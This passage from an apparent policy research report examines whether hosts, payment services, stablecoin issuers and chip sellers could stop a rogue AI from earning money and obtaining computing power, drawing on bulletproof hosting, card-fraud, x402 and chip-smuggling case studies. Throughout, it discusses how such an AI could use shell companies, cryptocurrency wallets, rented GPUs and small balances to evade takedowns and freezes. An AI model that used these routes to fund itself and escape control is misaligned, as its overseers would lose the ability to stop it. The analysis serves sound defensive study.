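These figures don't quite fit together. A snapshot from that December found 438 addresses in the whole network, so Funnull held about 170 at Amazon and Microsoft. If it typically held that many, and acquired all 1,400 over two years (roughly as long as Silent Push had been tracking its use of Amazon), then by Little's law the average address lasted nearly three months. Either Funnull held unusually many addresses that December, or a minority of addresses lasted much longer than a few weeks. The second explanation is plausible, because the report mentions Microsoft addresses that stayed with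 Funnull for "significant periods of time". As in the model, a few slow closures could account for many of the addresses Funnull held at any one time.

Funnull appears to have used stolen or fraudulent accounts. Amazon confirmed that Funnull obtained servers by fraud and added that Funnull never paid for them. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Amazon wouldn't specify whether the accounts were hijacked, opened with stolen cards or obtained in some other way. Knowing this would show which check failed, since an identity check at sign-up might stop a stranger with a stolen card but not one using a hijacked account.

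In a statement that Silent Push printed in full, Amazon denied ignoring the activity or profiting from it. It said it had known of the activity and was already suspending accounts before it saw the report, and that it then suspended more. It also complained that the researchers had never used its abuse-reporting channel and that it had learned of their findings from a journalist. Microsoft told KrebsOnSecurity that it enforced its rules when it detected violations, and also encouraged people to report suspicious activity.

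Silent Push replied that outsiders could trace all the addresses to the same network, and that one Amazon address was still active when it published. Its researchers wondered why the companies kept closing accounts without using what they had learned to find the next ones. They acknowledged that, as far as they knew, a cloud company could trace the addresses this way only if it was already looking for certain names.

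It seems fair to call Amazon unwitting when the first accounts appeared. That is harder to argue after more than a thousand addresses, because a reasonable firm might have looked for a pattern by then. But Amazon was losing money on these accounts, so unlike a willing supplier, which gets paid, it had no motive to ignore them.

Richard Hummel of the network security company NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that quick takedowns hardly matter for some attackers, who can do their damage within an hour and then open another account. A rogue AI that had to earn the money for its hosting would depend much more on staying online. Even so, Funnull's success in replacing its accounts suggests that takedowns alone may not be enough, because new accounts cost it so little that it could afford to lose them regularly.

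On May 29, 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* links Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam websites reported to the FBI. American victims of those websites reported losing more than $200 million. The sanctions bar Americans from doing business with Funnull, and a company that breaks the rule can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know whom it was serving.

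The sanctions give American cloud companies a reason to look harder, but they don't help them recognise Funnull behind a stolen account. An FBI advisory published the same day was probably more useful for that. According to Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory*, it covered activity between October 2023 and April 2025 and included technical details that hosts could search for. Sanctions also don't always cut a host off from its suppliers, as Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* reports of another host, Aeza.

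### Security at smaller GPU-rental firms

An AI that ran its own large model would need GPUs, and many of the companies that rent them out are small and new. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters (groups of linked machines) at 25 of these companies. Several separated their customers poorly. At one, the testers could read monitoring data about every other customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. Another was running software more than two years out of date, and the testers used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run programs on another's machines. The company later fixed the problem.

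The companies had all provided machines for the tests, so other companies that didn't take part may be worse. SemiAnalysis knew of only one smaller GPU-rental firm that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws.

Weak security is a separate problem from weak customer checks. A company with excellent security might rent to anybody with a working card, and a company that verifies every customer's identity can still let one of them take over another's machines. A rogue AI that got in this way would run on computing that a genuine customer had rented, much as an agent did at Modal. Many of the GPUs at the company with the exposed monitoring data were idle, and an intruder on an idle machine might go unnoticed for longer.

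The data exposed in the tests included some tenants' own customers, because those tenants were reselling the GPUs they rented. The gap in customer checks that let bulletproof resellers into ordinary networks therefore exists in this market too, although nothing suggests that these resellers were doing anything wrong.

Better AI could make the security problem more urgent. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the time left to secure critical infrastructure was shrinking, because AI agents could become superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. CybersecAsia's *As more AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Pachocki wanted outside auditors or regulators to enforce safety thresholds on AI developers. A GPU-rental firm with two-year-old software is poorly prepared for such agents, though the warning wasn't about these firms in particular. SemiAnalysis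 is more sceptical about the effects so far, having looked for signs that AI had sharply increased the number of publicly disclosed software flaws and found only a few.

### Where a large AI model differs from a criminal website

Criminals can run a website on almost any server, so they can replace one cheap machine with another. A small agent that sends prompts to a model running elsewhere could use the same kind of server, so the evidence from criminal hosting applies to it fairly well. It would still need an account with whoever ran the model. An AI that runs its own large model needs machines with enough GPU memory, which are more expensive and harder to find. Even the dollar-an-hour system that Qu and colleagues cite would cost about $730 a month, about five times the price of MaxiDed's typical abuse-tolerant dedicated server, and the largest models cost far more to run.

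More than a hundred companies rent out GPUs, so spare capacity may be a greater limit than the number of companies. MaxiDed's merchants had about five abuse-tolerant offers for every one they sold. A GPU company with idle machines would be under pressure to accept doubtful customers, while one with a waiting list could turn them away without losing revenue.

Quick account closures would also disrupt a rogue AI that runs on a large model more than they disrupt a phishing operation. A criminal can copy a phishing page to a new server in minutes. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the AI would have to find another suitable machine before it lost the first. If GPU companies closed its accounts as quickly as Amazon closed most of Funnull's, it would have to find a new machine every few weeks.

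Hosts learn about many phishing and spam operations from outsiders' complaints. A rogue AI doing honest paid work might never prompt a complaint, so its host would have to notice something odd in how it used the machines. That is hardest where customers control whole machines. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading AI companies prefer to rent this way and to limit the host's access because they don't trust the host's security.

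## Measurements of payment services as a point of control

A rogue AI that earned its own money would need payment services both to collect its earnings and to pay its suppliers. Payments were a weak point for the bulletproof host MaxiDed until it began accepting cryptocurrencies. The best measurements come from an older campaign against online shops selling counterfeit drugs and software.

### Who checks whom in a card payment

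A card payment involves at least five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012). The customer gets a card from an issuing bank. The merchant has an account with an acquiring bank, which collects card payments for it. A card network such as Visa connects the two banks. Each bank checks its own client, so the issuing bank should know the cardholder and the acquiring bank the merchant. The network sets rules for the banks and can fine them or, as a last resort, stop them from offering merchant accounts.

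The acquiring bank has a financial reason to be careful, because it has to cover the refunds if customers dispute their payments after the merchant has disappeared. A provider might charge a risky merchant 10% or more of its revenue, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and commonly holds back another 10% for 90 to 180 days.

But the bank may never deal with the merchant directly. Many banks have independent sales firms sell their accounts, and some let a payment processor collect money for many small merchants. These arrangements are legitimate if everyone follows the network's rules. In factoring, a business or sales firm passes other merchants' sales through an account that the bank approved for a different purpose. The bank has checked a real company and sees that company's name on every payment. McCoy and colleagues found one seller of counterfeit software taking payments through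 the account of a Spanish car rental agency. The bank was in much the same position as a data centre that knows its reseller but not the reseller's customers.

### Test purchases from spam-advertised shops

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails over three months in 2010. They worked out which organisations ran the shops at those addresses, then tried to buy something from each major organisation. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 went far enough for the card issuer to identify the acquiring bank.

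Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them served the shops advertised in more than 95% of the spam for these goods. This is a share of advertising, not of sales, and a heavily advertised shop may sell little. The calculation also assumes that all of an organisation's shops used the same bank, which the purchases mostly confirmed.

Hosting was concentrated too, with one Romanian provider running over 10% of the web servers. But a shop could replace a lost host more easily than a lost bank. There were thousands of other hosts, and a virtual server from one that tolerated abuse could cost as little as $30 a month. There were also thousands of banks, but few would knowingly accept such risky business. Levchenko and colleagues found no intermediary offering a working merchant account in less than five days. When they repeated their purchases over the next four months, only one new bank appeared.

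Most of these banks probably knew what kind of shop they were serving, because 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the correct code for drug stores. The shops were mostly not hiding their line of business, but a correct code doesn't prove that a bank knew the shop was breaking the law.

### What happened when brand owners complained

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Brand owners began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which identified the acquiring bank and told it to act. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations for about two years, made 429 successful purchases and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account went out of use within 30 days of a complaint.

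The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from an organisation after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
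| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints led the drug sellers to switch banks but didn't make them more likely to stop taking cards. The software sellers stopped about twice as often after a complaint, although that is only six accounts out of 16. Messages from the sellers support this difference. One participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the counterfeit-software programmes had closed.

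McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against software sellers to the persistence of one large software maker, which pursued every seller and then every new account each seller opened. Complaints about drugs were less consistent. Even a seller that found another bank could lose the revenue its old bank was holding, which in many cases might exceed $1 million.

However, only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. A rogue AI doing honest work would give no brand owner a reason to complain, so someone else would have to start the process. Two software sellers also kept their accounts after they stopped offering the complaining company's products.

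The tougher rules also made the codes on payments less accurate. In 2010 close to 90% of drug payments carried the correct code. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery store. Some banks may have knowingly allowed this. Where they didn't, enforcement had moved sellers from banks that knew their business to banks they were deceiving.

### Card payments since 2012

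The sellers' payment processors adapted to the test purchases. In a 2016 talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described how they built systems to filter out investigators' orders and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. More recently, Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* found that networks of fake shops mainly try to hide the link between the website a victim sees and the merchant account that takes the money.

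Legitimate processors also share information. When one closes a merchant's account for fraud or repeated disputes, it can add the company to a Mastercard list that other processors consult, as GoDaddy explains to its customers. This list works like the shared blocklist in the simple model, and it too depends on the next processor recognising the company. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, counts 43 federal lawsuits that the US Federal Trade Commission has brought since 2001 against companies and people who process card payments. Some were accused of hiding fraud and others of ignoring signs of it. None of these sources gives a miss rate or a closure time to compare with the 2012 figures.

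### Why a rogue AI might not face the same bottleneck

Few banks would serve the spam shops because of what they sold. An AI doing bookkeeping in the name of a shell company would look like an ordinary small business, which thousands of banks and processors want as a customer. The concentration that Levchenko and colleagues found among the spam shops' banks would therefore be little help in stopping it. The bank's check on who owns the company would matter much more, but the field experiments on banks give little reason to rely on that check.

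Even slow replacement of payment accounts would hurt an AI's finances. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 a month and its processor, treating it as risky, holds back 10% for six months. The AI would have about $600 tied up and might lose all of it if the account closed. That amount would run the system that Qu and colleagues cite, which costs a dollar an hour, for 25 days.

The shops also depended on cards because their customers paid by card. After losing card processing, some shops tried PayPal, bank transfers or Bitcoin, and McCoy and colleagues report that the software sellers who did so had no success. This is weak evidence about an AI in 2026, because its clients could be companies or other software agents that already use cryptocurrency. When the AI is buying, it only has to find a host that accepts the money it has.

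Cryptocurrency removes the bank's identity check, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. Qu and colleagues consider this essential to a self-sovereign agent, which cannot open a bank account because it has no legal identity. They point out that some sellers of language model access and some newer cloud services already accept cryptocurrency.

### What x402 reveals about the payer

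The most widely used system for payments by software agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed and later handed to a foundation. An agent requests something from a server, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to pay and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. Payment is usually in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar (a stablecoin).

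According to Coinbase, x402 is meant to let software pay for a service the first time it calls one, without an account or card number. The seller therefore needs no customer record. In PayAI's published specification, a payment confirmation identifies the payer only by wallet address. The facilitator also receives the address and description of whatever the agent is buying, and *Hardening x402* (2026) notes that neither the facilitator nor the seller advertises how long it keeps such data. Outsiders learn less, because on the blockchain an x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

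Before each payment settles, Coinbase's facilitator screens both wallets against US sanctions lists and for signs of risky transactions. This might stop a wallet connected to a known theft, but a wallet that had only ever received fees for bookkeeping would presumably pass, even if an AI held the key. Sellers also don't have to use Coinbase's facilitator. Anyone can run one, and Coinbase acknowledges that a seller can verify and settle payments itself. Its documentation expects some companies to run private facilitators with their own KYC checks, but the system doesn't require such checks.

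x402 also removes one of the bank's reasons to be careful. Payments settle in about a second and can't be reversed, so no intermediary has to refund customers when a merchant disappears.

### How much agents really spend

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, with monthly volume falling since late 2025. Most of these transactions probably weren't purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain for x402. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents.

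They traced where wallets got their money and where it went next. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets, and the remaining 15% went to recipients with no detectable link to the payer. Of the money in that last group, they could show that only $187,861 reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. Genuine spending could be as high as $20.3 million if every payment they couldn't show to be fictitious was real.

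*Hardening x402* cites a much higher estimate, an annual rate of $600 million in early 2026. The totals that Ling and colleagues found on Base and a second blockchain, Solana, come to about $69 million a year. A looser definition of x402 payments could explain the gap, because all Base transfers with the same technical form, including those that did not use x402, came to $772 million.

Even the genuine spending is small compared with what a population of rogue agents would need. At a dollar an hour, the lower figure would cover the running costs of about 28 agents and the upper one about 3,000. Facilitators might therefore notice a sudden rise in spending on computing if they looked for it. Individual rogue payers would be harder to spot. Ling and colleagues point out that honest agents also pay automatically, frequently and in tiny identical amounts, so the patterns that expose fake trading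 in other markets don't work well here.

Linking wallets to a common operator can still be easier than identifying the operator. The 112 busiest paying wallets made half of all payments on Base, but once Ling and colleagues had grouped wallets by operator, just three operators accounted for half. A shared source of funds doesn't prove common control, though, because legitimate platforms also fund many customers' wallets from one account.

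### AP2 and the bank behind the card

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and its development is continuing at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2 covers purchases that an agent makes for a user and can work with ordinary cards. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant receives the order and signed proof that the agent may place it, while the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider (the company that supplies the user's payment method) receive a separate authorisation to pay.

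| Party | x402 | AP2 with a card |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Wallet address and request | Order and proof of authority |
| Intermediary | Facilitator: wallet address, amount, what the agent is buying | Credential provider: payment method, amount, possibly a user login |
| Customer's bank | None needed | Cardholder's identity, possibly a signal that an agent was involved |
| Public | Wallet addresses and amount | Nothing |

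The merchant can therefore learn that somebody authorised the purchase without learning who it was. A sample message in AP2's earlier documentation leaves the payer's name blank. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the credential provider may ask the user to log in, and any party can demand a further check. But the main identity check is still the one the bank made when it issued the card.

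That protection depends on the payment method. AP2 can also use x402, and then there may be no bank behind the payment. PayPal says trust in AP2 rests for now on signed authorisations and lists of approved participants. Such lists could keep out an unknown company, but they don't identify each approved company's users. There is no count of AP2 payments like the one for x402. Ling and colleagues call x402 the only such protocol that outsiders can observe on a blockchain at this scale.

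### Accepting wallet payments and not looking

A host that accepts stablecoins can still require customers to open an account and verify their identity. Under x402, buyers normally pay without an account, so a seller that wants to identify its customers has to add that step itself.

A careful provider might screen every payment, cap what an unidentified wallet can buy and ask for identification above the cap. If an AI still deceived the provider, the provider would be an unwitting supplier.

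Another provider might add wallet payments because the software was easy to install, without considering who could be paying. That would be closer to negligence. A provider that chose an unscreened facilitator because it preferred not to know would be a willing supplier. On the blockchain, all three would appear only as a wallet receiving money. Test purchases from an unidentified wallet could distinguish some of them.

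### Freezing stablecoins

The company that issues a stablecoin can stop a particular wallet from moving it, even though nobody can take away the wallet's key. Two stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, make up over 80% of the stablecoin market by value. Control over stablecoin payments is therefore about as concentrated as it was for spam-advertised goods, where three banks handled most of the payments. Issuers can't block payments in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, which have no issuer.

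Issuers have frozen more than $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC, according to totals cited in *StableAML* (2026). In January 2026 Tether made its largest freeze, blocking $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company (*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, 2026).

Freezes sometimes come too late to stop the owner from moving the money. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, studied USDT and USDC on the Ethereum blockchain from November 2017 to August 2025, when issuers froze over $1.5 billion there. At least 7.3% of the targeted USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. These are shares of addresses, not of money, and they leave out wallets that the owner had only partly emptied. Issuers don't publish when they decide to freeze a wallet, so the full delay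 is unknown. Part of it is technical, because a freeze is itself a blockchain transaction and the owner's transfer can go through first.

The greater difficulty with a rogue AI would be knowing which wallet to freeze. Most large freezes presumably start with a theft, a sanctions listing or a police request, and an agent earning fees for legitimate work might prompt none of these. A freeze would also capture very little money. An agent that cost a dollar an hour to run could keep a week's expenses, $168, in its wallet, and losing that would hurt it far less than losing its customers or its host.

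A freeze would do the most harm to agents that pool their money. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all copies of an agent draw on a single wallet, and another in which each copy has its own. An issuer could cut off the whole group at once by freezing a shared wallet, but would have to find every wallet if the copies held their own. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that share money with the developer to appear first, because they let the developer profit from the copies.

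## Case records from the trade in AI chips

Chip sellers usually cannot freeze what they have sold, as a stablecoin issuer can, so they have to find out who the buyer is before delivery. The best record of how well sellers do this comes from US export controls. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and has by default refused licences for China (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Some Chinese buyers obtained chips anyway through other companies, and the resulting criminal cases describe what those companies told the sellers. Many of the defendants deny the charges or have yet to stand trial, so most of these accounts are allegations.

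### Where sellers lose sight of the end user

Nvidia designs the chips in these cases, and a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC makes them. Companies such as Super Micro and Lenovo build them into servers, which they sell to data centres directly or through distributors and resellers. A data centre may then rent the servers to others. As in hosting, each company mainly knows its own customer. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that even if Nvidia checked its customers perfectly, it would still depend on the server maker to check its own.

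Buyers can also deceive the factory that makes the chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how chips made by TSMC reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions. A US rule on due diligence by chip factories is meant to prevent this.

A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so the seller has less reason to ask what the buyer will do with the chips. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

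### An order that two companies questioned

In October 2023 a man acting for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers from a California manufacturer for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and he signed a certificate stating that the servers weren't going there. *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, a March 2026 notice from the US Department of Justice, alleges that he and two partners intended from the start to send them to China.

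The buyer paid more than $20 million in January 2024. That month he asked the manufacturer to copy his partners into emails about a compliance review. The manufacturer replied that one partner's company was based in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February the chip designer tried to verify the Thai end user and couldn't. The sale fell through, as did a second order the buyer placed in April for another Thai company.

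The Daily Signal, citing the criminal complaint, reports that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities. Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its due diligence works well (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). It did work here, although the signed certificate did not help. The useful checks were an attempt to find the end user independently and an employee noticing who was missing from an email.

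### Lenovo and a Houston shell company

Hao Global, a shell company in Houston, agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, told Lenovo in October 2024 that the first batch was for an American end user, but it went to a company in Shenzhen. For the next order, worth $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand, but the real buyer was a Hong Kong logistics company.

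Lenovo could see that a little-known Houston company was placing very large orders, and that the supposed end user had changed from an American company to a Thai one. The source of the money was a clearer sign. More than $50 million came from China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu's bank was better placed to notice this than Lenovo, which may not have been able to see where the money came from.

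The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, first intercepted a shipment in February 2025, in Atlanta. The smugglers then moved their work to warehouses around New York. In May, agents acting on a tip removed pallets of chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips and paid a $1 million ransom, which went into a government account.

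Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and two other men have pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, counts 1,776 chips from this case as having arrived there, about a quarter of the number Hsu agreed to buy.

The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part. Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork. Grunewald asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. If so, it was negligent rather than unwitting. Lenovo did less than Nvidia had done with the Thai order a year earlier if it accepted Hsu's word about both end users without trying to reach them.

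### Dummy servers at Super Micro's customer

The largest case also involves Super Micro. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained around 80,000 chips.

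The indictment alleges that this company had no capacity to store or use so many servers, which was a strong warning sign. Super Micro sent auditors in August 2025, but the defendants had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers, and later used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection. The notice doesn't state whether either set of inspectors believed the servers were real, or how the investigation began. The episode suggests that inspectors should check that servers run as well as count them.

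Super Micro is not a defendant, as it emphasised in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, and prosecutors say its compliance team was deceived. But they charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Willy Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

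If the allegations are true, Super Micro's compliance staff were unwitting but some of its senior people were willing, so the company doesn't fit any one category of supplier. Its checks stopped an outsider's order in early 2024 but failed when insiders were helping the buyer. Better customer screening does little against insiders, so prosecuting the individuals seems more suitable.

### How the authorities treated sellers

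| Seller | Supposed buyer or end user | Size of orders | What exposed the scheme | Treatment of the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (2023–24) | Two Thai companies | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more | Questions from the seller and Nvidia | Reported the buyers |
| Lenovo | Houston shell company, with American and Thai end users | Over 7,000 chips for $160 million | A stopped shipment and a tip | Deceived |
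| Super Micro (2024–25) | Southeast Asian company | About 80,000 chips in servers worth $2.5 billion | Not public | Company deceived, two insiders charged |

Prosecutors charge sellers they believe took part in smuggling. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on allegations of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who alleges that the Chinese government was the buyer.

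Companies in other parts of the industry have been fined. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for semiconductor technology that reached China illegally. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, accounted for $252 million of this, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, for at least $95 million. Applied Materials had shipped its equipment through its own Korean subsidiary, and Cadence admitted that its employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university. Neither case involved a customer deceiving an AI-chip seller, so these penalties show little about whether fines would make negligent chip sellers more careful.

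### How many chips smugglers diverted

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS (2025)). Epoch AI more recently estimated that the chips smuggled through the end of 2025 provide as much computing power as a median of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing.

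Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates:

- **Diversion:** It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, equal to about 282,000 H100s. It discounted this for allegations that may be wrong, then divided by the share of smuggling it thought had come to light. The median was about 530,000.
- **Resale:** It multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for chips that bypass these dealers. The median was about 700,000.

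The weakest input is the share of diversion that had come to light. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and varying the share across that range can change the diversion estimate eightfold. Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, which made the combined range narrower than either original. The narrower range is reasonable only if the estimates' errors are largely independent, but both draw on some of the same news investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

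Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the reported chips. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly held far fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate, partly because Megaspeed was reported to have other suppliers. But a new indictment in December 2026 alleges that the Super Micro servers were for "Megaspeed and other customers" (Faisal, *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, 2026). If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Super Micro total, the number of reported chips would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000.

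None of these figures gives a miss rate for sellers, which would require a count of every bad order, including those that sellers quietly turned down. The 25% is the share of smuggling that somebody discovered, often long after delivery, not the share of bad orders that sellers refused. Epoch AI also leaves out attempts known to have failed, such as the Thai orders.

The buyers also had resources that a rogue AI might lack. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 12 Chinese state-affiliated organisations buying restricted Nvidia chips. The smugglers could pay $20 million in advance and send teams to warehouses. But these people left evidence, including the group chats that investigators read and possibly the tip in New Jersey. A rogue AI with only one or two helpers would have less money and labour, but fewer people might report it.

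### The official warning signs

BIS published a list of 11 warning signs in May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They include:

- a customer that first bought advanced chips after the controls began in October 2022, or bought many more afterwards;
- a company with almost no online presence, or with an address that belongs to a law firm, virtual office or shipping company;
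- an unknown delivery address, or a customer that won't disclose where its parent company is based;
- a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling or space for the servers;
- a cloud company that can't confirm its users aren't headquartered in China.

The guidance also recommends seven checks, such as when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. It advises suppliers to visit the data centre or rely on an independent auditor. The guidance is not a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that it gives sellers "knowledge" that can trigger a duty to get a licence. BIS also says that exporters may not "self-blind", which is close to the distinction between a willing supplier and a negligent one.

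Some of these checks match the known cases well. The question about power and space was the right one to ask Super Micro's customer. In a Florida case, the smugglers used a fake real estate business in Tampa as a front (Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025)). A seller who compared that line of business with an order for hundreds of AI chips would have had good reason to stop. But the right warning sign is easy to find in hindsight. A fair test would also count how many honest customers the list flags. The incorporation date is a poor signal on its own, because every legitimate AI company founded in the past four years would fail that check.

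The list would be less useful against a rogue AI because much of it is about links to China. An American shell company with no foreign owner would raise none of those flags, though it might still have a thin website or a virtual office. A residential address counts as a warning sign only when the order is too large for personal use, so a small purchase delivered to a home would not raise that flag.

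### Chips that can prove where they are

Location verification would let a seller keep checking after delivery. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away it can be. If v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip,

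distance ≤ v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, so a late reply justifies further questions but does not prove smuggling.

A check that requires a signed reply would have addressed the weakness in the Super Micro audit, since a dummy server can't sign one. The evidence in the official notices on the three main cases comes from audits, paperwork, messages and surveillance, not from the chips themselves.

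At the end of 2025, US law did not require location verification. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May to make it mandatory for advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional monitoring software that could report where customers' chips were. The software helps honest data centres keep track of their equipment, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

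Checking a chip's location would also miss many rogue AIs. An AI could control the company that bought the chip while the chip stayed exactly where the buyer promised, such as in a data centre in Ohio. Location verification would help only if the chip moved unexpectedly, or if the seller combined it with a record of who owned and operated each machine.

### Whether a rogue AI would need restricted chips

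The restrictions limit where chips can go, so a rogue AI that stayed in the United States could buy the same chips legally through a shell company. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will extend the controls by requiring licences for shipments to five countries, with an exception for some American companies. A US rule of November 2026 also covers remote access to chips. Neither measure is aimed at an AI buying or renting chips within the United States.

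The amount of hardware a rogue AI needs depends mostly on the size of its model. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. People sell such cards second-hand without asking who is buying, and no list of warning signs is likely to change that. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which is too much for any ordinary gaming computer but fits on eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

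Lenovo charged Hao Global $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards that each hold up to eight H100s, or $180,000 a board. An AI that earned $1,000 a month would need 15 years to save that much, even if it spent nothing. A better-funded one could afford a board, but its order would be tiny compared with those in the criminal cases. Epoch AI mentions a $120 million order, more than 600 times the price of one board, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

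A rogue AI that bought a machine would still need a human helper or a willing data centre to take delivery, install it and pay for its electricity, and either might notice something suspicious. Renting avoids these steps and costs far less at the start, so a rogue AI would probably rent before it tried to buy. Checks on chip sales would then matter mainly when the rental company buys its machines.

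## Tests of whether a service can tell that a customer is an AI agent

A rogue AI that rented its machines would probably sign up through a website, where no salesperson could notice anything odd about the order. The website would still receive technical details about the visitor, which services have long used to keep out bots, programs that automate what people do online. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that bots account for between 30% and 50% of web traffic.

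| Check | What it measures | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle (CAPTCHA) | Ability to do a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software | Whether software can now do it too |
| Browser and network fingerprint | The software, device settings and connection behind a visit | Who is using them |
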